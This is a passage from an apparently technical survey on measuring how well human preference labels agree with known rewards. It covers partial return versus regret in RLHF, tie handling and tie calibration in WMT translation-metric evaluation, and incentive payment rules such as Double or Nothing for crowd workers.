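With $q = 0.2$, a labeler who is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one who is right 60% of the time scores 56%. The faulty key lowers both scores and shrinks the difference between the labelers from 30 points to 18. Exact ties in the returns add to the problem, since a researcher must either drop those pairs or mark a well-founded choice as wrong.

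No single value of $q$ applies to every task. In the first stage of data collection, Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret give different winners. Accuracy based on partial return would therefore be lower on their dataset than on randomly chosen pairs from the same map.

The mismatch also affects the learned reward. If people choose by regret but a researcher fits the partial-return model, the best fit assigns each move its negative regret, known in reinforcement learning as the optimal advantage. In the first example, each move toward the destination gets 0 and each move away gets −2, so the two segments total 0 and −6. This learned reward looks wrong when compared with the known reward, because it ranks two segments whose returns are equal, but an agent that follows it would still drive to the destination. *Learning Optimal Advantage from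 Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of treating the optimal advantage as a reward.

In the delivery study, fitting the partial-return model to the first-stage answers produced an agent that did worse than one moving at random. Besides the mismatch, another possible cause was that the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. Changing the reward for each move from −1 to +1 would therefore add the same amount to both returns and leave every predicted preference unchanged, but it would teach the agent to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues collected a second set of pairs to fix this. With enough human answers, both models then led to nearly optimal agents, although the regret model needed fewer answers.

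### Objections to regret and alternatives

Regret has a practical weakness as an answer key because it requires the best possible total reward from every state. A program can calculate this exactly on a small grid but can only estimate it on a simulated robot, so a disagreement between a person and the key might come from a bad estimate. The labeler also needs to know roughly how well things could go from each state, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less plausible where people have little expertise.

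Later proposals relax this assumption. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) ignores the starting state and adds a final-state value to the partial return. This value approximates the reward to follow and need not come from optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) repeats the objection that people may prefer one of two segments with equal partial returns because of how it ends. It places its model between partial return and regret, and assumes only that a person understands how the policy being judged would continue. Under all of these models, a person can clearly prefer one segment even when the partial returns tie.

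Knox and colleagues tested a similar idea, which adds the best possible total from the final state to the partial return. Regret worked as well or better for learning a reward. However, their human evidence comes from one grid without random events, and from people they had taught to think in terms of profit.

### Teaching people to use the key

People's answers also depend on what researchers show and ask them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model without changing what they wanted. They tested three methods:

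- **Showing the quantities.** The interface displayed each segment's partial return or regret while people chose.
- **Training.** People practised judging segments by the chosen model before they gave their preferences.
- **Rewording the question.** Only the question on the screen changed.

The first two methods brought answers close to whichever model the researchers had chosen. New wording also moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. When people were trained on a model and then had to apply it in a new domain, their answers did not conform to one of the models at all, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

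These results suggest that answers that disagree with the returns are not always mistakes. If instructions can move people toward either partial return or regret, a low score may mean only that nobody told the labelers which one to use. Researchers who intend to score answers by partial return could train labelers to judge that way. The score would then measure how well people apply a rule they have been taught, and would be weak evidence of how they would judge a task that has no known reward. Showing labelers the quantities would not work for such tasks either, because it requires the reward function that preference learning is supposed to replace.

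### Displayed returns in Residual Reward Models

The interface in *Residual Reward Models* also showed each segment's return, but only as a tiebreaker. The task was a robot arm opening a window, and the researchers discouraged ties so that each of the 400 queries would produce a decision.

Copying the higher number can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose labelers can judge 70% of the pairs by eye, with 85% accuracy, and have no idea about the other 30%. If they guess on those, they score 74.5% overall. If they choose the higher number instead, they score 89.5%, although they judge the clips no better. Banning ties makes this worse, because labelers who would honestly answer "equal" copy the answer key instead.

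The number may also influence labelers who do have an opinion, so removing the unclear pairs afterwards would not fully correct the accuracy figure. The labels may still be useful for training an agent.

Disagreement is more informative when labelers have seen both returns, because they can hardly have misjudged which was higher. In the comparisons that *Residual Reward Models* illustrates, most labelers chose the lower-return segment even though they had seen both returns. But the paper gives no counts for these comparisons, and they were chosen to illustrate disagreement, so they cannot show how common it was.

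The reward function for this task suggests how such cases can arise. It gives up to 10 points per step, depending on how far open the window is and how close the hand is to the handle. An arm that rests on the handle of an open window gets the maximum at every step, while one that opens the window smoothly gets less until it has nearly finished. A person asked which clip shows the task better might well choose the one where the arm opens the window.

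### Sixty percent agreement on drone acrobatics

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) measured the disagreement directly. One person compared simulated flights of a drone learning the powerloop, a repeated vertical loop. The researchers then checked the answers against a handwritten reward. The counts were:

| Higher reward | Person chose flight 1 | Person chose flight 2 | Person said "tie" |
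|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Flight 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

The reported agreement of 60.7% leaves out the 76 ties. The person could also answer "I can't tell", in which case the researchers discarded the pair and showed another. They showed 1,064 pairs to obtain 1,000 labels, so there were 64 skips. The same answers give these scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Answered-only | 561/924 = 60.7% |
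| All-query | 561/1,064 = 52.7% |
| Half-credit | 631/1,064 = 59.3% |
| Three-way, without a tie band | 561/1,000 = 56.1% |

The handwritten reward never produced a tie, so without a tie band all 76 ties count as errors. But the scoring rule matters less here than in many earlier examples, because the person chose a flight on 87% of the pairs. Even if every tie and skip had counted as correct, the score would have been only 66%. Most of the shortfall comes from 363 decisive answers that contradict the reward.

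The person who gave the answers had also written the reward. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* concludes that the disagreement comes from the limits of handwritten rewards rather than inexperience. People judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which are hard to express as a sum of rewards for each step. They also cannot see energy use or exact rotation rates, and their view depends on the camera angle.

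Familiarity with the task rules out one kind of error, but someone who labels a thousand pairs can still get tired or click the wrong button. A third of the pairs were chosen because several reward models disagreed on them, which tends to produce close pairs. The table also shows that the person agreed with the reward on 66% of decisive answers when flight 1 had the higher reward, but on only 55% when flight 2 did. If the numbers correspond to positions on the screen, this imbalance may come from a habit of favouring one side. It could also arise without such a habit, for example if newer flights more often came first. Either way, the average of the two percentages is 60%, so correcting the imbalance would hardly change the overall agreement.

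An agent trained on the person's labels flew powerloops on a real drone, so the labels contained useful information. Agents trained on the handwritten reward, or on synthetic labels made from it, also flew powerloops, so the flights don't resolve the disagreement between the person and the reward function.

### Telling a mismatch from a labeling error

A labeling error is an answer that the labeler would take back after a closer look. In a mismatch, the labeler would stand by the answer because the key measures something else. Both lower the score by the same amount. More careful labelers or a majority vote can reduce errors, but fixing a mismatch requires a different key or different instructions.

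A single agreement figure cannot distinguish guessing from firm disagreement with the reward. In the drone study, we would expect 60.7% agreement from a person who matched the reward on 21% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, but also from a person with firm opinions that differ from the reward on 39% of the pairs. Showing the same pairs again would distinguish these cases, because the guesser would repeat only about 61% of the earlier answers, while the person with firm opinions would repeat nearly all of them.

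Agreement among several labelers provides similar evidence. If 45 of 50 people choose the lower-return clip, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because independent mistakes would rarely favor one clip so heavily. Metcalf and colleagues collected fifty votes per pair, which would allow this test wherever their crowd disagreed with the synthetic labels. But agreement does not prove that people are right about the task, since the camera angle may have caused them all to miss the same thing.

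Disagreements on pairs with large reward gaps are more revealing than those on close pairs, because errors of perception should become rare as the gap grows, as they did in *DAPPER*. People who keep choosing the lower return at large gaps are probably judging by something the return leaves out, but they could also be inattentive. Knox and colleagues interpreted a preference for hitting a sheep as inattention. Inattention or a misunderstood rule is the more likely explanation in that case, since both partial return and regret rank a collision far below a safe drive.

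A second answer key extends this reasoning. If one segment is better by both partial return and regret and a labeler picks the other, a labeling error is more likely. If the keys differ and people consistently follow one of them, a mismatch between the other key and what people judge by is more likely. A researcher can therefore compare labelers on the pairs where both keys agree and report the rest separately, including pairs that are ties under only one key. The second key has to be fixed in advance or tested on answers that were not used to choose it, because a researcher who tries enough keys will eventually find one that makes almost any set of labels look accurate.

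## Credit for correct ties in machine translation evaluation

Trying many tie-band widths can inflate a score, just as trying many answer keys can. Machine translation researchers have the most experience with this problem, because their standard accuracy measure gives credit for correct ties and uses a tie threshold fitted to the data.

Machine translation researchers test metrics, which are programs that give each translation a quality score. They check whether a metric orders each pair of translations of the same source text as human raters did. The human scores are the answer key, and the metric takes the labeler's place. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs a competition for such metrics.

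Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that human raters' scores tied for 53% of English–German pairs, 44% of English–Russian pairs and 42% of Chinese–English pairs in WMT's 2022 data. The raters were expert translators who marked the errors in each translation, and a translation's score was the sum of its error weights. In most of the tied pairs, neither translation contained an error.

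### How versions of Kendall's tau treat ties

For years, WMT ranked metrics by Kendall's τ, a correlation between −1 and 1 that compares the order of pairs. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the metric orders as the raters did and $D$ the number it orders the opposite way. The other pairs are tied only by the raters ($T_h$), only by the metric ($T_m$), or by both ($T_{hm}$). WMT has used four versions of τ:

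| Version | Formula | Used at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{10}$ | $(C - D - T_m)/(C + D + T_m)$ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| $\tau_{13}$ | $(C - D)/(C + D)$ | 2013 |
| $\tau_{14}$ | $(C - D)/(C + D + T_m)$ | 2014–2016 |
| $\tau_b$ | $(C - D)/\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}$ | 2021–2022 |

$\tau_{10}$, $\tau_{13}$ and $\tau_{14}$ leave out every pair that the raters tied. On the remaining pairs, each is one of the accuracy rules for labelers rescaled to $2x - 1$, where $x$ is all-query accuracy for $\tau_{10}$, answered-only accuracy for $\tau_{13}$ and half-credit accuracy for $\tau_{14}$. Within a decade, WMT's organizers had tried all three ways of counting a tie by the metric, but none gave a metric credit for tying when the raters did.

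Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem using six translations that raters scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including all six ties. A second metric scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six ties. Under $\tau_{10}$, $\tau_{13}$ and $\tau_{14}$, the second metric gets 1.0 and the first gets 0.78. Under $\tau_b$, the first gets 0.78 and the second gets 0.77.

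Developers could also exploit these rules. WMT calculated $\tau_b$ separately for each source text and averaged the results. If a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, $\tau_b$ is zero divided by zero, and the text is left out of the average. A developer could therefore exclude difficult texts by making the metric tie all their translations. To test this, Deutsch and colleagues grouped the scores of Metric-X, a neural network that outputs decimal scores, into a few equal-width buckets. Its correlation rose by a large margin because fewer texts counted.

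This loophole affected the 2022 English–German ranking. MaTESe, a metric that predicts errors and adds up their weights, had a $\tau_b$ of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered 773 texts, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296. Answered-only accuracy has the same weakness.

Under $\tau_{10}$, developers had the opposite incentive. A tie carries the same penalty as a wrong order, so developers could improve a metric's score by replacing its ties with random orderings. This would have raised MaTESe's score from −0.459 to about 0.15.

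### Accuracy with correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose to count a pair as correct if the metric orders it as the raters did or if both declare a tie:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}.$$

This is three-way accuracy using the raters' own ties instead of a tie band. No source text has to be excluded, because the formula is defined even when every score is the same. In the example with six translations, the first metric scores 93% and the second 60%.

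Metrics that output decimals almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so they miss nearly all the pairs that raters tied. Suppose the raters tied 40 of 100 pairs, and a metric that never ties orders 48 of the other 60 correctly. Its accuracy is 48%, and ordering all 60 correctly would raise it only to 60%.

However, many of the metric's score differences may be too small to matter. Suppose a researcher treats all differences below some threshold as ties. This correctly labels 25 of the 40 human ties but also turns 8 correct orderings into ties. The metric then has 40 correct orderings and 25 correct ties, for an accuracy of 65%. Any of its 12 wrong orderings that become ties still count as wrong.

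Accuracy alone doesn't measure how good the ties are, so Deutsch and colleagues also define precision and recall for ties. If 5 of the wrong orderings became ties, the metric would tie 38 pairs, with a precision of 25/38 (66%) and a recall of 25/40 (62.5%).

### Choosing the threshold by tie calibration

Tie calibration finds the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. It sorts all pairs by the difference in the metric's scores and turns them into ties step by step, starting with the smallest difference. After each step, it recalculates the accuracy against the raters' unchanged scores.

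The second metric in the six-translation example starts with 9 correct pairs. Tying all pairs with a difference of 1 gains three human ties and loses two correct orderings, so 10 pairs are correct. Raising the threshold to 2 gains two more ties and loses two more orderings, so the total stays at 10. At 3 the total falls back to 9, and at 5 every pair is tied, so only the 6 human ties are correct. Calibration raises this metric's accuracy from 60% to 67%, still far below the 93% of the metric that produced the ties without calibration.

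On the 2022 English–German data, calibration changed the ranking considerably. The table includes GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, COMET-22, another neural network with decimal scores, and an artificial metric that ties every pair:

| Metric | Pairs it ties | Accuracy before calibration | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 32.5% | 59.4% |
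| MaTESe | 71.9% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Always tie | 100% | 53.4% | 53.4% |

Before calibration, always tying ranked fourth of 18, ahead of Metric-X in eleventh place. Afterward, Metric-X was first and always tying was last.

The calibrated scores need to be compared with that last row. Calibration can always choose a threshold wide enough to tie every pair, so it can raise any metric's score to at least the share of human ties. REUSE, a metric whose orderings were slightly worse than chance, rose from 31.9% to 53.4% in this way. The best metric scored only 7 points above this floor.

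Calibration mostly creates ties between good translations. For Metric-X on Chinese–English, the pairs tied by calibration had higher average scores than pairs in general, which fits the large number of error-free pairs in the human data. Deutsch and colleagues suggest extending the method by first finding a cutoff for perfect translations and then calibrating on the remaining pairs.

### Objections and replies

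Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, recommend against calibrating the tie threshold on the test set, which uses the same human scores to choose the threshold and to grade the metric. They also conclude that WMT's 2023 method, which included tie calibration, favoured metrics with continuous scores and metrics trained to imitate human ratings.

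One likely reason for an advantage of continuous scores is that calibration can only add ties. A metric with decimal scores can reach almost any share of ties. GEMBA-GPT-4 tied 70% of the English–German pairs before calibration, while the raters tied 53%, and no threshold could lower its share.

When Deutsch and colleagues compared English–Russian translations across all source texts, the raters tied only about 22% of pairs. MaTESe tied about 73%, a share that follows from the published coefficients. Its $\tau_{13}$ was the highest of 17 metrics, equivalent to an answered-only accuracy of 76%, but its calibrated accuracy was 39%, which ranked fifteenth.

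Deutsch and colleagues argue that their measure has no systematic bias for or against ties, because randomly breaking a tie may make a correct answer wrong. On these data, though, breaking all of MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its uncalibrated accuracy from 38% to about 45%. If the raters also tied a fraction $q$ of the pairs that a metric ties, each tie scores $q$ points on average and a coin flip scores $(1-q)/2$, so the coin flip is better when $q$ is below one third. For MaTESe, $q$ was about 27%.

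Deutsch and colleagues had tested calibration on held-out data before Perrella and colleagues raised their objection. They chose a threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 on the 2021 data and applied it to the 2022 data, and vice versa. For English–German, accuracy changed by a relative 2%. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer. They suspect the cause was the difference in the share of human ties, which was 23% in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

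They still defend calibration on the test set. In their view, the threshold is a hidden quantity to be estimated for each dataset, and giving every metric its best threshold allows a fair comparison even if thresholds don't transfer. They point to a precedent in speech translation, where researchers have evaluated systems with ideal sentence boundaries.

This defence is reasonable for ranking metrics with continuous scores, but weaker if the calibrated accuracy is meant to predict how a metric will perform on new translations. Fitting to noise is a minor concern in either case, since calibration fits one number to more than 100,000 pairs. When Deutsch and colleagues searched for that number in samples of the pairs, some as small as 10%, the accuracy changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A metric mainly gains information from the test labels about how often the raters tied.

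Another limitation is that the threshold assumes a given difference means the same everywhere on the metric's scale, although thresholds based on relative differences gave similar results. The threshold also breaks transitivity, as the tie band of LiRE's teacher does.

Another objection is that the measure can overrate metrics that have little information. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) tested "sentinel" metrics, which Perrella and colleagues had designed to lack something essential. One receives only the translation, not the source text, so it can assess fluency but not whether the meaning is right. On WMT's 2024 English–German data, accuracy with ties ranked it sixth, while an alternative measure, which correlates the differences between metric scores with the differences between human scores, ranked it sixteenth. Sixteenth is more plausible, but *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* acknowledges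 that nobody knows the true order of the metrics.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT has kept the measure despite these objections. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used accuracy with tie calibration to judge scores for individual translations. They followed Perrella and colleagues' advice to compare only translations of the same source text, but they don't describe using held-out data to choose the threshold.

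Human ties were much rarer than in 2022. In most language pairs, raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 on a slider and saw only the source texts whose translations differed most. One sentinel metric, which uses only the source text, provides an estimate of the tie share. It gives all translations of a text the same score, so it ties every pair and its accuracy equals the share of human ties. That accuracy averaged 19.3% across the 14 language pairs with reference translations, compared with 53.4% for always predicting a tie on English–German in 2022.

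The change may have lowered the scores of language models used as judges. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of whole translation systems, but its accuracy on individual translations was 48.9%, slightly below the 49.4% of the sentinel that is given only the translation. Claude 4 scored 35.2%, and the leading metric, YiSi-1, scored 55.8%. If the language models used only a few round numbers, they would have tied many pairs that the raters ranked, and calibration could not have fixed this. Ties probably don't explain the whole result, because several trained metrics with decimal scores also scored lower than simpler ones. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages as possible causes.

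The score-prediction task of WMT (2026) again uses human scores from 0 to 100. According to its description, the task will rank entries by their correlation with those scores, both for individual translations and for whole systems, but the details of the evaluation are left open. Practice also varies outside WMT. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for speech translation, computes $\tau_b$ for individual translations.

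The overview by WMT (2026) describes a new task of deciding whether a translation is free of errors. Most human ties in 2022 were between error-free translations. Participants who submit scores must also submit the cutoff above which a translation counts as error-free. The deadline was 2 August, and WMT did not expect the human judgements to be complete until around September, so nobody could tune the cutoff on the test labels. This cutoff applies to single translations, but researchers could require participants to submit a tie threshold in advance too.

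### Choosing a tie band for a known reward

With a known reward, the tie band to calibrate is the key's, because the key has a reward gap for every pair, while a person who presses "left" or "right" gives no score to threshold. A researcher can sort the pairs by reward gap and search for the band width at which the key agrees most often with the labeler. This fitted value could replace B-Pref's fixed setting of 0.1.

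The calculation is the same as tie calibration, with the reward replacing the metric and the labeler replacing the raters. It therefore grades the reward function, measuring how well the reward can reproduce a person's answers with the best possible threshold. Using it to grade the labeler can be badly misleading. A labeler who always answers "equal" would score 100%, whereas a metric that always ties at WMT scores only the share of human ties, because the human ratings are fixed.

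A researcher can avoid this by choosing the band on one set of labels, preferably from other people, and using it unchanged to score every labeler on new queries. Keeping the two sets separate matters more here than at WMT because preference studies have far fewer pairs. Suppose a labeler answers "equal" on a random half of the queries, regardless of the reward gap, and picks the better segment on the rest. The expected three-way accuracy is 50% for any band fixed in advance. If the researcher picks the best band after seeing the answers, chance alone raises the average score to about 57.5% with 100 queries and 50.8% with 10,000.

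The two sets of queries should also come from the same selection method. The Chinese–English threshold did not transfer between two years with very different shares of ties, and query selection can change that share just as much, so a band fitted to random pairs of clips may be the wrong width for pairs on which reward models disagree.

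## Payment rules for workers who may skip questions

Fixing the tie band in advance stops researchers from tuning a labeler's score, but labelers who know the rule and whose pay depends on the score can still adjust their answers to raise it. Uni-RLHF, for example, discarded the labels of crowd workers who scored too low on a few expert-labeled pairs. If a worker wants to keep the job, whether it is better to choose or skip on a doubtful pair depends on how the score counts skips.

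### When answering pays

Suppose a labeler compares two segments and believes that the one they favour is better with probability $p$. Then $p$ is at least one half, because otherwise they would favour the other segment.

Under all-query accuracy, an answer earns $p$ on average and a skip earns nothing, so labelers do best by answering every query, even those they haven't looked at. Under half credit, a skip earns one half and an answer earns $p$ on average, which is never less, so labelers still have no reason to skip.

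Answered-only accuracy has the opposite problem. If a labeler has $C$ correct answers out of $n$ decisive ones, one more answer with probability $p$ of being correct brings the expected accuracy to $(C + p)/(n + 1)$. This is higher than before only if $p$ is greater than $C/n$, so the labeler gains by skipping any pair on which they are less sure than their accuracy on the rest. Each such skip raises the accuracy that the remaining pairs must exceed to be worth answering. A labeler who is 95%, 85%, 75% and 55% sure about four pairs gains by skipping the last, then the third, then the second, which leaves only one answer. An employer can require a minimum answered share, but labelers would then answer just enough of the easiest pairs to reach it. Three-way accuracy has the same weakness because it also leaves out skips.

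Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and a skip earns 0, answering pays when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

| Rule | Answer when |
|---|---|
| All-query accuracy | Always |
| Half-credit accuracy | Always (no gain or loss at $p = 0.5$) |
| Answered-only accuracy | $p$ exceeds the accuracy on the other answers |
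| Penalty of 1 | $p$ exceeds 0.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | $p$ exceeds 0.75 |
| Penalty of 9 | $p$ exceeds 0.9 |

A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer ranks labelers by right answers minus wrong ones, as half credit for skips does. In a two-way comparison, labelers have a reason to skip only if the penalty is greater than 1.

The penalty can also change which labeler scores higher. In the earlier example, labeler A had 50 right answers and 10 wrong, and labeler B had 72 right and 28 wrong. With a penalty of 1, B leads by 44 points to 40, but with a penalty of 3, A has 20 points and B has −12. The lead changes at a penalty of about 1.22, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 55%, the accuracy of B's additional answers.

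An employer who wants workers to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold $T$ can set the penalty for a wrong answer to $T/(1 - T)$. The best threshold depends on how the labels will be used. Hesitant labels were useful in Stiennon and colleagues' training data, which favours a low threshold for training, but a test set needs a higher one.

### The Double or Nothing mechanism

Crowdsourcing websites generally don't let employers charge workers for mistakes. An employer can avoid negative payments by adding a constant to every score, so that a right answer earns the full amount, a skip earns a fraction $T$ of it and a wrong answer earns nothing. The threshold stays the same, but a worker who skips everything collects $T$ of the maximum pay, and one who picks at random between two options collects half on average.

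Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a rule that pays such workers much less. The employer mixes a few check questions with known answers into the task at random and bases the bonus on those alone. The bonus starts at a small amount. Each correct answer to a check question multiplies it by $1/T$, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. With $G$ check questions, a maximum bonus of $\mu$, $C$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

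$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} \mu\, T^{\,G - C} & \text{if } W = 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } W > 0. \end{cases}$$

If $T$ is one half, each correct answer doubles the bonus, which explains the name.

That threshold is too low for a comparison of two segments, because a pure guess already has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose instead that $T$ is 0.75, the maximum bonus is 64 cents and there are three check questions. The bonus starts at 27 cents and rises to 36, 48 and 64 cents with successive correct answers. The table compares it with the additive rule, which pays 21.3 cents for a right answer and 16 cents for a skip:

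| Result on the three check questions | Additive rule | Double or Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 64 cents | 64 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 58.7 cents | 48 cents |
| Two right, one wrong | 42.7 cents | 0 |
| Three skipped | 48 cents | 27 cents |
| Random guesses, on average | 32 cents | 8 cents |

A worker with a current bonus of $b$ can skip and keep it, or answer for a chance $p$ of raising it to $b/T$. Answering gives an average bonus of $pb/T$, which is more than $b$ only if $p$ exceeds $T$. Because $b$ cancels out, earlier answers don't affect the decision. Workers also gain by choosing the option they think is most likely to be correct, since the expected bonus rises with $p$.

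The argument requires that every question have exactly one correct answer and that workers know how sure they are of each answer. Their confidence in different answers must be independent, and they must want to maximize their expected pay. They must also be unable to tell which questions are checks, so that they treat every question as a possible check.

### Why a single error costs the whole bonus

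Shah and Zhou derived the harsh-looking penalty of losing everything for one mistake from two requirements. The first is that the rule be incentive-compatible, meaning that workers earn the most on average by answering when their confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below. The second is a mild condition they call "no free lunch", under which a worker who attempts some check questions and gets all of those wrong receives the minimum payment. They proved that Double or Nothing is the only rule that meets both requirements.

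The proof starts with a worker whose confidence is exactly $T$. This worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, or the threshold would be somewhere else. With the results on all other check questions held fixed, this means that

$$T \times \text{pay if right} + (1 - T) \times \text{pay if wrong} = \text{pay if skipped}.$$

The condition sets the bonus at zero for a worker who gets one check question wrong and skips the others. If the worker answers a second question instead of skipping it, the equation requires the bonuses for a right and a wrong answer to average zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step for the other questions shows that one error always cancels the bonus, however many answers are right.

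If a worker has made no other errors, "pay if wrong" in the equation is therefore zero, and a right answer must pay $1/T$ times as much as a skip. The maximum bonus then determines the starting amount.

Shah and Zhou also proved that no other incentive-compatible rule with the same maximum payment pays as little to workers who guess at random. But the bonus for skipping every question still has to be above zero, because otherwise workers who were unsure of every answer would have nothing to lose by guessing instead of skipping.

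### Experiments with paid workers

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2013. They used nine tasks with definite answers, such as recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurry text. Each task had three groups of 35 workers. The first group had no skip option and earned a fixed amount for each correct check question. The second could answer "I'm not sure" and was paid by Double or Nothing. The third worked under an extended version of that rule with two levels of confidence. All workers had completed at least 100 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of at least 95%.

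In the bridge task, the first group earned 5 cents for each right answer on three check questions. For the second group, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by half with each right answer, up to about 20 cents. Growth by half corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Random guessing would earn 7.5 cents on average under the first rule and 2.5 cents under the second.

The third group could mark an answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure". A right answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40%, and a wrong one halved it. Under this rule, a worker's best choice is to skip below 56% confidence, mark "moderately sure" up to 83%, and mark "absolutely sure" above that. The labels show which answers the workers doubted, without losing those answers.

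Among attempted questions, error rates were much lower in both groups that could skip. Total pay was similar for all three groups and slightly lower for these two in most tasks. Zhou's slides on *Double or Nothing* give figures for three tasks:

| Task | Questions | Threshold | Skipped | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge (two options) | 21 | 2/3 | 20% | 75% |
| Dog breeds (ten options) | 85 | 1/2 | 25% | 60% |
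| Text transcription | 12 | 1/3 | 25% | 50% |

The slides don't define the error rate. If it covers only attempted questions, skipping could produce reductions this large without anyone working more carefully. Suppose a worker gets 200 two-choice questions, guesses on 40 and gets 20 of those wrong, and also gets 5 wrong among the 160 they think they know. Their error rate is 25 out of 200, or 12.5%. If they skip the 40 instead of guessing, it is 5 out of 160, or 3.1%, which is a 75% reduction.

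Comparing majority votes gives better evidence. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers from each group and took the most common answer to each question. They then scored every question, with partial credit if the correct answer tied for first. In most cases, the groups that could skip had fewer errors, often by half or more.

Guessing makes a majority vote less accurate because two wrong guesses can outvote a worker who knows the answer. One of the paper's simulations assumes that a worker is certain of half the answers and has no idea about the rest. If all three workers must answer a question with two options, the majority is wrong 15.6% of the time. If they skip when they don't know, the result is wrong only when all three skip and a coin flip picks the wrong answer, which happens 6.25% of the time.

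The experiments can't show how much the payment rule contributed, because no group had a skip button with ordinary pay. The button alone, or the instruction to use it when unsure, might have removed many of the guesses. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They did not expect people to master the rule in a few minutes for small sums, and doubted that moderate changes in the amounts would make much difference. They think the guarantee matters more over the long run, when workers have time to look for ways to exploit a rule.

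### Cautious and overconfident workers

A worker who dislikes risk will skip too often, because answering puts the whole bonus at stake. If the worker values money by its square root, so that four times the bonus is only twice as good, answering is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. A threshold of 75% then becomes 87%. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this if the employer knows how the worker values money. In the 64-cent example, the bonus would start at 11 cents and each correct answer would multiply it by 1.78 instead of 1.33. Employers rarely know this, and it differs between workers. Shah and Zhou consider the problem small for tasks worth a few tens of cents, since someone who does dozens of them a day earns close to the average anyway.

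Overconfidence leads to the opposite mistake. Someone who feels 80% sure but is right 65% of the time will answer when the threshold is 75%, and no payment rule based on people's own confidence can prevent this. Shah and Zhou ran simulations in which workers' errors in judging their own accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and found little change in the results. But those errors went in both directions, so the simulations don't cover a crowd that is overconfident as a whole.

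### Check questions for preference labels

The mechanism is harder to apply to preference labels because it requires check questions with reliable answers. Shah and Zhou acknowledge that these may not exist for subjective preferences. They point to other methods that pay workers based on how their answers compare with other workers' answers, though these methods offer weaker guarantees.

When a known reward is the answer key, a labeler can lose the bonus without making a mistake. If the reward contradicts a careful labeler's judgement on 10% of pairs, a labeler who always reports that judgement will pass all seven check questions only 48% of the time. The person who judged drone flights in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* agreed with the handwritten reward on 60.7% of decisive answers. With a threshold of two thirds, that person would earn more by skipping every pair, unless they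 could tell where the reward would agree with them. Workers who wanted the bonus would learn to predict the reward function instead of reporting what they preferred.

The mechanism also has no place for a tie answer, since it scores only right answers, wrong answers and skips. A labeler who is certain that two clips are equally good has only a 50% chance of picking the key's winner, so they do best to skip, and the reward model never receives the tie label. If the interface offered "equal" but the key always had a winner, an honest tie on a check question would cancel the bonus. An employer could add a tie band to the key and treat "equal" as a third answer, but labelers would then have to judge whether the gap fell inside a band whose width they might not know.

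In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to reward effort with a contract that pays a base salary and a bonus for passing a test on check questions. In their model of preference labeling, annotators choose one of two texts and cannot skip. An annotator who isn't paying attention picks at random.

Their main theoretical result is that the outcome becomes certain much more slowly as the test gets longer if annotators adapt their effort to it. With fixed effort, a longer test would quickly make the outcome nearly certain for anyone clearly above the pass mark. Annotators who know this can reduce their effort until they are only just above the mark, so the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ check questions.

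Liu and colleagues recommend check questions that have clear answers and look like the rest of the task. They found such questions by picking the pairs on which a reward model's prediction was most one-sided. In most of the six preference datasets they used, the model's prediction matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most one-sided predictions. In an experiment with 90 annotators on the website Prolific, they compared these questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type, they measured the difference in accuracy on ordinary questions between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one. The difference was larger for the realistic questions.

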